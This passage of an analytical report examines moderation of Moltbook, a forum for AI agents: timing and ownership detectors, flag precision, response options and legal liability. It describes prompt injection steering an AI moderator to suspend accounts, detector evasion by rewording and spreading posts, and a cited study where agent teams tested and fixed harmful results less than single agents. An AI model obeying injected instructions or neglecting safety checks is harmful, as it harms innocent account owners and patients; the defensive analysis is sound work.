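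With so few gaps, even the choice of formula matters. Many statistics programs divide the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of gaps, which would raise the second score to 1.3. A score of 0.9 would rise to 1.04, which would move the account to a different category.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's category | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
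| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group. Those groups make up only 2.7% and 9.6% of all 55,932 accounts, and the method left the rest unclassified.

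The main objection is that software can easily score 1 or more without human help. If a program posts at random moments, at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts equals their mean, so the coefficient is 1. An agent that posts whenever it sees something interesting would behave roughly like this.

Agents on a strict timer can score just as high, because they don't post on every visit. Wilson and colleagues used a heartbeat file with the instruction to post only "if inspired". If an agent posts on a random share *p* of its visits, the coefficient of variation of the time between its posts is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its visits.

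Outside events can also make a timer look irregular. Moltbook cut the heartbeat interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. The table gives scores for invented accounts that had no person involved after setup.

| Fully automated account | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 |
| Visits every 30 minutes and posts on one visit in ten, at random | 0.95 |
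| Posts at random moments | 1.0 |
| Posts every four hours for nine days, then every 30 minutes for five | 1.2 |
| Posts every four hours for ten days in total, with a 68-hour outage in between | 1.6 |
| Posts every 30 minutes, on a laptop that is off for eight hours each night | 1.8 |

Li would rate the last four human-influenced or borderline. The laptop example may be common. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours. They took this as a sign that people were running most agents interactively, but agents on computers that their owners switch off at night would produce the same pattern.

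Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same measure to the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study, this time including comments. They also classed 99 of these accounts as irregular, with coefficients above 0.7, but concluded that the accounts were automated because the irregularity came from rapid bursts separated by pauses. Of 545,833 gaps, 26.1% were shorter than a second. A high coefficient can therefore come from either a person with an uneven day or a script that works in batches.

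A low coefficient is not good evidence of an autonomous agent either, because a few lines of code can post a fixed text every two hours without a language model, and a person can write posts in advance and schedule them. Li's autonomous accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour heartbeat allows only six visits a day, so many of them must have been following another timer.

Eziz looked for the four-hour heartbeat in the combined activity of all accounts and found almost none. The rhythm measured 0.03 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all accounts act at the same point in the cycle). This is weak evidence against individual agents running on timers, since agents that owners installed at different times would wake at different times.

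Li also concluded from the scores that no viral theme on Moltbook began with a clearly autonomous account, a conclusion that was widely reported. Li traced six themes to their first posts, and the posting times gave a usable score for four of the accounts. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include none about half the time. The posting times therefore add little support for the conclusion, but it may still be right, because reporters traced much of the same material to people's prompts.

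### The 44-hour shutdown

Li didn't know how any of the accounts were operated, so could not check the ratings directly. The other available signals, promotional wording and the owners' X profiles, didn't help because they had almost no relation to posting regularity (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both). Li interprets this as evidence that the signals and regularity capture separate aspects of human influence, but one would also expect this result if regularity didn't measure human influence at all.

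The main check therefore used the shutdown (44 hours, by Li's count) that followed the database exposure. Moltbook reset every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li expected accounts with an attentive person behind them to return first. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The test is partly circular. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of two or three days, and the table above shows that one such gap can push a perfect timer above 1. Li describes removing very short gaps but not the shutdown gap. If that gap was left in, the accounts that came back early would look irregular because they had posted before the shutdown.

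Every account also had to reconnect, including those that ran on timers. The order in which they returned shows which owners noticed the problem quickly, but an owner who noticed quickly may never have written a post.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. The 36.9% in the comparison does not match the 54.8% that Li reports for the whole study. Elsewhere Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did, and gives an autonomous share of 47.9% for the three days after the restart. According to the paper's timestamps, the shutdown lasted about 68 hours, from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February.

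The site may not have been fully closed for that long. Four accounts that Li studied posted 101 comments on 2 February. Comments resume in Eziz's archive at 04:20 that day, and the archive also holds 38,166 posts from the preceding 41.7 hours. If all of those posts came from the seven hours before the shutdown Li reports, the site would have been running at about three times its usual rate. Li warns that errors may remain because the study took less than three weeks.

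An operator could do much better with its own log. It can measure the gaps between visits instead of posts, since an agent on a timer requests /home or the instruction file even when it writes nothing. It could also test the method on accounts whose operation it knows, such as the agents of Wilson and colleagues, which ran on a 20-minute schedule. When some sessions hit limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different pace, so the test would include the irregularities of real automation.

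Even a perfect measure of timing would not show who chose the content, because an owner can write detailed instructions once and have the agent follow them on a timer for months. A platform that wants to label posts as human-directed probably has to ask owners and accept that some will lie.

### Do several accounts share an owner?

The four accounts that Li studied closely produced the largest comment flood on record from Moltbook's first weeks. They wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which made up 32.4% of the 405,707 comments Li had collected up to and including that day. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. They mostly chose posts with fewer than ten upvotes and commented about 12 minutes after publication, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

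The 32% is a share of Li's collection, and other collections were much larger. Ayan's data has 4.4 million comments from 5 February alone, and by that count the four accounts wrote less than 3% of the day's comments.

Li concludes from the 12-second gap that one person controlled all four accounts. But independent scripts watching the list of newest posts would also arrive close together, and half of all first comments on Moltbook came within a minute. Li does not report the typical gap between other pairs of busy accounts for comparison. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than usual, with an average similarity of 0.157 between two comments by the same account, against 0.258 for other accounts. Li later allows that there may have been several operators. One operator with varied prompts could produce the same variety, though, so it is weak evidence against a single operator.

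Data from Zhang and colleagues makes a connection more likely. Three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site, with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, and three busy commenters are unlikely to have received such high scores independently. The highest upvote count that Zerhoudi and colleagues found was 7,858, so Moltbook had probably removed the votes or the posts by the time they collected their data.

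The operator could have stopped the flood with a simple counter, without any of this analysis. The four accounts averaged one comment every three seconds, all day, under a published limit of 100 a day, so a counter would have flagged them within minutes. After 5 February their share of collected comments fell to 0.5%, and other accounts appeared with different timing, including one that usually waited three seconds between comments. A detector built to find 12-second gaps would have missed these new accounts.

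Zhang and colleagues searched more broadly for shared ownership. The 3,734 accounts they flagged, 13.7% of those they studied, each showed at least one of four signals:

- **Duplicates.** Different accounts published identical posts or comments.
- **Joint activity.** The researchers divided time into ten-minute windows and compared the windows in which two accounts were active. They flagged 160 pairs that shared more than half of their combined windows. The closest pair was active together in 61 of 64.
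- **Name patterns.** They found 301 groups of accounts with the same name and different numbers. The largest had 141 members.
- **Self-replies.** They flagged 1,183 accounts that had commented on their own posts.

Only 20 accounts showed three or more of these signals, and some of the signals are weak. An author who comments under their own post may be answering a reader, which Moltbook's instructions encourage. Token transactions have a fixed format, so strangers using the same token will publish identical lines. Two unrelated agents with 30-minute timers have about a one-in-three chance of always waking in the same ten-minute window.

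How many accounts appear to share a name pattern depends on how loosely the researcher defines one. Li removed endings such as "bot" and "gpt" before comparing names and found that 31% of accounts in an early sample belonged to groups of three or more with matching names. One of the largest groups had 125 accounts named some version of "Gpt", a name that many unrelated people could have picked.

Lu and colleagues flagged far more accounts. They examined 174,458 accounts active between January and March and labeled 115,232 of them (66.1%) "puppets" for showing at least one of four signals.

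| Signal | Accounts flagged | Needs a second account? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 847 posts in three months | 410 | No |
| At least three posts in a row, each under a second apart | 98,504 | No |
| Near-identical text, including an account's own earlier posts | 80,960 | No |
| More than ten accounts posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 | Yes |

Only the last signal requires several accounts to act together, and it flagged 27 accounts. The result depends almost entirely on the two middle signals. Requiring at least two signals lowers the share to 37.0%, and requiring three leaves 32 accounts.

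Lu and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. With 200 accounts, this estimate of precision is accurate to within three or four percentage points. The rule's recall, the share of all puppets it catches, is unknown because nobody has a list of the real ones. The researchers call 66.1% a lower bound, but if 6% of the flags are wrong, the confirmed share is about 62%. It is also unclear how an inspector could confirm shared control without access to ownership records.

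### Posts less than a second apart

Lu and colleagues say that "human-mediated agents" cannot post less than a second apart. Three posts in two seconds would be strong evidence of a bot on a forum for people, but every account on Moltbook is meant to be software, so the same evidence there shows only that the account is being used as intended.

Rapid posting makes it less likely that a model read the site and wrote each post in turn, but a program can prepare several posts and send them together, or run several copies of a model at once. A faulty program may also resend a request when the server is slow to answer, creating two or three copies of one post. That fault would trigger both the burst and duplicate signals, so an account with both is not necessarily twice as suspicious.

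A burst is more informative about the platform. Moltbook limited established accounts to one post every 30 minutes, so if the timestamps are correct, its servers failed to enforce the limit for tens of thousands of accounts. If the limit worked, the operator could count refused requests instead. A program that hits the limit once is probably careless, but one that hits it 5,000 times a day needs attention regardless of who owns it.

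### Testing detectors on known campaigns

The Moltbook studies give no way to tell how many coordinated accounts they missed. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) studied this problem on Telegram by adding artificial campaigns to a copy of real data from 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, for which a language model wrote ordinary posts as cover and posts pushing a fictional story. The paper then tested whether standard detectors ranked the campaign channels above the real ones.

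Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random campaign channel above a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector for identical text scored 1.0 when the channels copied each other, but between 0.36 and 0.53 when each rewrote the message. The detector for simultaneous posting scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but between 0.42 and 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. An attacker with a language model can make both changes at almost no cost.

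A detector that compares meaning did much better. It found every campaign whose channels each posted the story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Slower campaigns were harder to find. When the channels posted a vaguer story once a day in their own words, the score was still 0.94, but only about one of the ten channels the detector rated most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

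The researchers also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote the ordinary channels too. There, the detector that compares meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The one that compares wording scored 0.60 and 0.63 in two runs of one campaign, and the remaining detectors did no better than guessing. The simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as strongly as the real ones did, so a campaign no longer stood out. The simulation used one model for everything, whereas a real forum has several, but Moltbook's text is also repetitive. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of its comments were exact copies of others, so similar text on Moltbook is a poor sign that accounts share an owner.

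Some of the simulated ordinary channels repeated the campaign's story after reading it, and the detectors then flagged several of them as members of the campaign. An operator could also mistake agents that have only been persuaded for members. The log of reads would help, because it shows which accounts received the story before repeating it.

To detect shared ownership, operators can compare email addresses, network addresses, the accounts that owners used for claims, and key creation times. These are better evidence than text or timing, but none is conclusive alone. Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents ran from one server, whereas a careful attacker would use many. A reasonable approach is to use similar text or timing to select accounts for a closer look, then use the ownership records to decide.

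### Is the behaviour harmful?

To detect abuse, the operator has to look at what accounts do and say. Some harms have a clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues searched Moltbook for strings that look like API keys and found 572 matches from 101 accounts. A server can run this search before it publishes a post. Their wider search for sensitive information, which also covered internal addresses and system prompts, found 25,376 matches, and a single account produced 8,118 of them. Grouping the matches by account would let a reviewer deal with about a third of them by looking at one account.

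Detecting other harms takes judgement, and keywords are a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to classify 13.63% of posts as about security and attacks. That figure could include harmless posts, because many agents work on software and a warning about an attack contains the same words as the attack.

A language model can read the context, but running a large one on every post is expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a small, fast model checks every post, a larger one examines the unclear cases, and people review what the models flag. The larger model can also summarise the evidence for the reviewer.

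The number of posts flagged as abusive depends partly on the model. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models trained to follow instructions, labelled too few texts as abusive, while Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained on human feedback, labelled too many. These models are old, but an operator switching models should still run the current and new ones on the same labelled posts. Otherwise, it could mistake a jump in flagged posts caused by the switch for a wave of abuse.

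As with private messages, the reviewing model should be able to return a label and nothing else, because posts can contain injected instructions.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and 1% of them are abusive. A detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

1. There are 1,000 abusive accounts, and the detector flags 950 of them.
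2. There are 99,000 honest accounts, and the detector flags 1,980 of them.
3. The detector flags 2,930 accounts in total, and 950 of these are abusive, or 32%.

About two in three flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector correctly clears 98% of honest accounts. Honest accounts are so numerous that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than the abusive accounts do. The share of wrong flags depends strongly on how common abuse is and how often the detector flags honest accounts.

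| Abusive accounts | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 11,300 | 84% |
| 1% | 2% | 2,930 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1,148 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,093 | 5% |

Catching more of the abusive accounts would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 1,000 would still be right about only 34% of its flags. An operator should therefore first reduce wrong flags, even if that means missing some abuse.

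The same arithmetic explains why Lu and colleagues' rule can reach 94% precision. If about 62% of accounts have the property it looks for, even flagging accounts at random would be right about 62% of the time. The precision would be much lower for a rare kind of abuse.

A second check can make the flags much more accurate. If the operator ran another detector with the same error rates on the 2,930 flagged accounts, it would keep about 903 abusive accounts and 40 honest ones, so 96% of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Detectors for burst timing and duplicate text may make related ones, because one faulty program can trigger both. Checking timing and then ownership records is a better combination.

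Repeated scans increase the share of honest accounts that are wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags a random 2% of honest accounts each week, about 65% of them will have been flagged at least once after a year. Operators should let flags expire or count only those that recur within a short period.

Spending five minutes on each of the 2,930 flagged accounts would take one person about 244 hours, or six working weeks. Suspending all of them without review would shut out 1,980 honest accounts to stop 950 abusive ones. The operator can estimate its own detector's precision by having people review a random sample of flagged accounts, and can get a rough idea of how much abuse the detector misses by having them review a random sample of unflagged ones. If abuse is rare, the unflagged sample has to be large. With 50 abusive accounts among 97,070 unflagged ones, a reviewer would have to look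 at about 1,900 accounts to find one.

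## Acting on what monitoring finds

Many flagged accounts are honest, so an operator should use mild, reversible responses when the evidence is weak and severe ones only after a person has checked the case.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who may suffer by mistake | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the account | An excessive rate, whatever the content | Agents in a lively thread, or programs that resend failed requests | It ends by itself after a set time |
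| Hide a post | A filter match or a few reports | Authors who quote an attack to warn others | The owner asks for a review, and the server restores the post with a new date |
| Revoke the key | Signs that somebody else holds it | Owners who moved their agent to a new computer | The owner logs in and collects a new key |
| Suspend the agent | Repeated harm that a person has confirmed | Agents that obeyed an injected instruction | The owner appeals to someone who didn't make the decision |
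| Suspend all of an owner's agents | Ownership records, and harm from several agents | Companies with one faulty agent, and strangers wrongly linked to an attacker | The same, with the evidence for each link |
| Reset every key | A leak of many keys | Every honest owner, especially those who rarely check | Each owner logs in and collects a new key |

When the server slows an account, it should return an error stating the limit and when it ends, because an agent can read this and wait. Without an explanation, a program may keep resending its request. Hardly anyone needs to appeal a slowdown that ends after an hour.

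Some platforms use shadow bans, which hide all of an account's posts from others without notifying the account. Moltbook's AI moderator did this, according to Mint. Shadow bans work badly against agents. An attacker can discover one in seconds by reading the site from a second account. Moltbook's API even returned a spam flag with each post, according to the list of collected fields in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting et al., 2026). But an honest owner may pay for weeks to run an agent whose posts nobody sees, and can't appeal a ban they don't know about.

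Revoking a key is the right response when someone has stolen it. 404 Media reported that while Moltbook's database was exposed, anyone could take control of any agent on the site and post as it, so suspending the agent would have punished the victim. If the agent has saved an attacker's claims in its notes, it will go on acting on them even with a new key, so the owner has to clean the notes before the agent gets one. An unclaimed agent has no owner who can log in, so revoking its key closes the account permanently unless the operator lets somebody claim it afterwards.

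Operators that suspend an agent should send its owner a notice that names the rule it broke and shows the posts that broke it. The *Terms of Use* of SpaceMolt, an online game that admits AI agents, hold agents to the same standards as human players and let the operators suspend a player immediately and without prior notice, including for conduct they find "otherwise objectionable". Immediate suspension makes sense for an account that posts every three seconds, but the operator can still explain the suspension afterwards. Owners should appeal through their own login, and only once per decision, because an agent can write an unlimited number of fluent appeals for very little money.

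To suspend all of an owner's agents, a platform's operator has to know who the owner is. Moltbook's owners claimed their agents through X accounts, but those accounts would rarely have helped, because only eight of them had more than one agent. Text and timing signals would have linked many more accounts, but some of those links would have been between strangers who chose similar names. If one of a company's twenty support agents starts spreading an attack, the platform's operator can suspend that agent and let the others read but not post until somebody has checked them.

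Moltbook has reset all its keys at least once, after the database exposure. Claw Times, a little-known news site, reports a second reset on 16 March 2026 that required owners to accept new terms and complete human verification to get their agents back. If keys have leaked, the operator has to stop all writing immediately. If it only wants owners to accept new terms, it can email them and keep the old keys valid for reading the site for a few more weeks, so that an owner on holiday doesn't lose an agent.

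### How much of Moltbook's content was harmful

The largest classification of harmful content on Moltbook covers about 2.5 million posts and comments. It extends labels from a much smaller set in four steps:

1. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts from before 1 February and drew 381 at random. Two researchers labelled each by topic and on a five-level scale: safe, edgy, toxic (insults and hate speech), manipulative (such as fear appeals or demands for obedience) and malicious (such as scams).
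2. GPT-5.2 labelled the same 381 posts and matched the researchers on 91.86%. It then labelled the rest, which produced 44,376 usable examples.
3. Zerhoudi and colleagues converted each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They grouped the examples for each label into 20 clusters and calculated the centre of each cluster.
4. They gave each of 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments the label of the nearest centre.

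By this method, 688,418 items, or 27.6%, were toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten most prolific authors of these items wrote 141,258 of them, or 20.5%.

*When Agents Talk* used similar categories, and a language model labelled every post directly. The table compares the three sets of results.

| Source | Items | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, to 31 January | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
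| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts, to 13 February | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments, to 9 March | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

The first two totals nearly match, but this is partly coincidence, because the split between toxic and manipulative posts is almost reversed. In *When Agents Talk*, human reviewers checked about 400 of the model's labels and disagreed most often with those for manipulation, which may be too broad a category. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts the model had labeled malicious, so about 1.5% is the best available estimate of the share of malicious posts.

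Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure for malicious content is about five times higher. Some of the difference may be real, because their data include comments and later weeks, but the labels are questionable for several reasons.

According to Jiang and colleagues, the researchers labelled only 381 of the 44,376 examples and a model labelled the rest, though Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the examples as the work of two human experts. A random sample of 381 would contain only about five malicious posts, far too few to measure how well the model recognises them. The researchers also found the harm scale difficult. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.44 in the first round of 100 posts and rose to 0.75 after they rewrote the guidelines.

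The examples were all posts from the first days, but 84% of the labeled items were comments, mostly from later weeks. A short comment such as "do it now" means little without the post above it.

The clustering also probably overcounts rare categories. It used 20 centres for the 633 malicious examples and 20 for the 32,399 safe ones, or one centre per 32 malicious posts and one per 1,620 safe posts. The method does not account for how common each label is, so a harmless post about crypto tokens can easily lie closer to a scam centre than to any safe one.

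The results by topic fit this explanation. Jiang and colleagues rated 6.34% of economic posts malicious, and Zerhoudi and colleagues rated 48.46% of economic items malicious. The share of political content rated safe fell from 39.74% to 0.22%. The nearest centre often seems to reflect an item's subject rather than its intent. The percentages by topic also imply about 241,000 malicious items in total, but the overall count is 179,136. An operator shouldn't punish anybody based on such labels, but the labels are good enough for deciding which accounts a person should look at first.

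### Acting on accounts or on posts

Ten authors wrote a fifth of the harmful content, so an operator could remove a lot of it with ten decisions. But those ten wrote about 276,000 items in all, or 11% of everything labelled, and about half of those items were not harmful. Their share of the harmful content was only about twice their share of all content.

The ten accounts are quite different from each other, so they call for different responses.

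| Author's rank | Harmful items | Harmful share of each author's output | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,447 | 35.0% | Block duplicates, because the account's comments were nearly identical |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 | 76,965 | 63.5% to 65.4% | Check whether they have one owner |
| 6 | 14,576 | 65.4% | Have a person review the account |
| 8 | 13,285 | 23.6% | Enforce the posting limit |
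| 9 and 10 | 13,985 | 99.1% and 93.9% | Have a person confirm the labels, then suspend |

The eighth account had a lower harmful share than the average author's 28.7%, and it made the list only because it wrote so much. The five accounts in the second row had similar harmful shares, upvote counts and variety in their comments, so they may have run the same program or belonged to one owner. If they had one owner, a single decision would have dealt with more than half of the ten authors' harmful items.

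Enforcing Moltbook's published limits on volume would have removed at least 78% of what these ten accounts wrote, and it would not have required any labels. The limits of 100 comments a day and one post every 30 minutes allow an account at most 5,920 items in 40 days, so ten accounts could have written at most 59,200.

The other four fifths of the harmful items came from about 30,500 authors, who wrote 18 each on average, so here the operator has to act on posts. *When Agents Talk* has an example of each situation among the posts it classed as malicious. Two accounts wrote about 207 posts promoting a trading-signal scam, so suspending both would have ended it. Another 112 accounts posted roughly one cryptocurrency scam link each. Suspending them would have achieved little, because they had already posted their links, but blocking the links would have stopped anyone else from posting them.

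Rules that count offences need care, because agents write so much. Many forums for people suspend a member after three offences. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, an honest agent that writes 100 posts a day has about a 32% chance of three or more false flags after one day, and about 76% after two. Under a three-offence rule, almost every honest agent this busy would be suspended within a week. An operator can avoid this by looking at the share of an account's posts that are harmful as well as the number, and by having a person confirm each offence before it counts.

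### AI moderators and human reviewers

Schlicht had an AI agent called Clawd Clawderberg moderate Moltbook, and it also welcomed new members and wrote announcements. In an NBC News interview during launch week, quoted by Mint, he said the agent deleted spam and shadow-banned abusive accounts on its own, and added, "I have no idea what he's doing."

The main problem with this arrangement is that nobody could explain a decision to an owner who complained. It also doesn't seem to have worked very well. The timeline in *When Agents Talk* shows that the two accounts behind the spam flood of 31 January began posting in bulk at 15:49 UTC and were still posting at 20:53. The moderator may have deleted some of these posts, but after five hours neither it nor a rate limit had stopped the accounts from posting.

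An AI moderator that can suspend accounts is also risky, because an injected instruction could make it suspend someone else's account. If the model only returns a label, ordinary code can choose the response from a fixed table. The code can slow accounts and hide posts automatically, but a person should approve suspensions. For every action, the server should log the post, the rule, the label and the model version, so the operator can answer appeals and undo batches of mistakes.

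Human reviewers can explain their decisions and are not vulnerable to prompt injection, but they are slow. At 20,000 posts a day, the 1.5% that are malicious come to about 300. If a model flagged exactly those posts, reviewing them at five minutes each would take 25 hours a day, or about three full-time reviewers. If only a third of its flags were correct, the operator would need nine. Reviewing the 12.9% of posts that are manipulative would take another 27 reviewers even with perfect flagging, and they would often disagree with each other.

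Language models can speed up review by summarising the evidence, and Kath and colleagues describe systems that also draft an explanation citing the relevant policy. Reviewers should see the original posts too, because a summary can leave out an important sentence. Even with this help, other agents will usually have read a post before a reviewer sees it, so reviewers are most useful for confirming severe responses and hearing appeals.

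### Warnings from other agents

Agents on the platform read new posts within seconds, so they could warn each other before a reviewer sees the post. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such warnings in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They classed a post as action-inducing if it contained at least one word or phrase that prompts action, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found 7,173 such posts (18.4%). They then sorted the comments by keyword into endorsement, warnings, toxic replies and everything else.

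Most comments fell into the last group. Endorsements outnumbered warnings overall, but posts with instructions received a larger share of warnings and slightly fewer endorsements than other posts. Toxic replies were rare on both kinds of post. Manik and Wang take this as evidence that agents selectively challenge risky instructions without anyone moderating them.

The evidence is fairly weak, because keyword matching doesn't separate dangerous instructions from recipes. A post about installing software will attract comments with words like "unsafe" and "risky" even if nobody objects to it. The study used an archive that lacks most comments, and it had no information on whether any agent heeded a warning. Still, the finding fits with that of Zhang and colleagues, who counted more replies warning against attack posts than complying with them. Agents on Moltbook apparently object in words, although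 they almost never downvote.

A warning left in a comment reaches only the agents that open the thread, and many read just the feed. If agents could report a post through an endpoint, the server could attach a caution to the post wherever it appears, or hide it until somebody has reviewed it. An attacker could use the same endpoint to hide honest posts, so the platform should count only one report per owner and stop accepting reports from accounts whose reports turn out to be false.

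Each agent may still leave the reporting to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who don't help in an emergency. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it explains why teams of AI agents act less safely than a single agent running the same model.

In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both targets. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7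 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

A language model analysed the transcripts for the causes of the gap. Teams tested the finished program less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix those they discovered. Together, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. In another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points) and the same behaviours explained them less well.

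Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked better, and it worked best when combined with a written safety specification from the project manager.

These experiments used only Claude models working towards a shared goal, whereas agents on a forum are strangers with different owners, so the result applies only loosely. But if telling eight teammates that each is responsible has little effect, asking 100,000 agents in an instruction file to report harmful posts will probably have little effect either. An operator could instead appoint a few agents in each community, add checking for harmful posts to their heartbeat checklists, and let them hide a post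 until a person reviews it. These agents should have different owners, so that one attacker can't take over a whole community.

### What outsiders can check

Moltbook's public API lets outsiders check some of its moderation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook had marked 131,657 posts (10.0%) and 72,342 comments (1.1%) in their dataset as spam. Researchers can compare these flags with their own labels to estimate how much spam Moltbook misses. They can't see why it flagged a post, whether a person or a program decided, which accounts it has slowed or shadow-banned, or how many appeals succeeded.

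Limits on requests also restrict what outsiders can see. Ting et al. planned to collect 10,000 posts and got 3,050, partly because of these limits. At the rate limit that Ayan reports, requesting the comments on each of Moltbook's 2.4 million posts just once would take more than 16 days, and the longest threads would still be incomplete. Abusive accounts often flood threads, so outsiders know least about the threads that most need moderation. They also miss posts that appear and are deleted between their visits, so they can't credit the operator for removing those posts quickly.

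The argument for wider access is that without it, only the operator can test its own claims. Outside researchers discovered the open database, the ten prolific authors and Moltbook's failure to enforce its limits. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers a right to internal data, but only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Moltbook is almost certainly far below that.

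But the same data help attackers. A spammer who can read the spam flag can adjust a text until the flag disappears. Public archives also keep personal information after the author has deleted it, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,237 different email addresses in theirs. They tested the leaked credentials they found and could not confirm that any worked, but several were days old by then, and a thief would have tried them sooner.

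An operator can meet most of these objections by publishing files instead of raising the limits for everyone. A daily random sample of complete threads would be more useful than millions of truncated ones and would put less load on the server. The operator could remove credentials and addresses first and delay the release of spam flags by a few weeks. It could also publish how often it used each response and how many decisions it reversed on appeal.

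### Who answers for an agent's posts

Within three months, Moltbook's terms assigned responsibility for AI agents in two different ways. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated January, made agents "responsible for the content they post" and their owners responsible for monitoring and managing them. An agent has no money and can't appear in court, so making agents responsible had no practical effect.

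Moltbook replaced these terms in mid-March, days after Meta announced the purchase. The new terms make users "solely responsible" for what their agents do, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. Users must also be at least 13. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the terms also warn people not to rely on AI-generated content for decisions.

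Such a clause is part of a contract between the owner and the platform, so it doesn't stop someone harmed by a post from suing Meta. Courts may also refuse to apply it when the platform itself was at fault, for example if another leak let strangers post as somebody's agent. About 93% of registered accounts have no confirmed owner, so for those accounts it may be impossible to show that any person accepted the terms.

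Under the Digital Services Act, a platform isn't liable for illegal content that a user stores there if it doesn't know about it and removes it quickly once it does. The act doesn't mention AI agents. Its rights and duties apply to people and organisations, so the user is presumably the agent's owner. Several of its rules affect the responses described above:

- A platform that hides a post or suspends an account must give the user reasons, if it has their contact details. Secret shadow bans are therefore hard to justify in the EU, although the act makes an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content.
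- Users can challenge a decision free of charge for six months, and software alone may not decide the complaint. Small companies are exempt, as Moltbook probably was before the sale.
- Before suspending someone for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content, a platform must warn them and consider both the number of illegal items and their share of everything the person posted.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies supply and use AI systems, but not who pays for the damage an agent's post causes. Since August 2026, it has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it is on a forum for agents. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The duties for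 those who use AI don't cover personal, non-professional use, so most hobbyists with an agent on Moltbook are exempt from them. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most claims for damage caused by AI to national law.

Courts and legislators have mostly rejected the idea that people and organisations can shift blame to an AI system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot misinformed, and dismissed the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents the same month, under which the people and organisations that deploy agents remain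 accountable for them.

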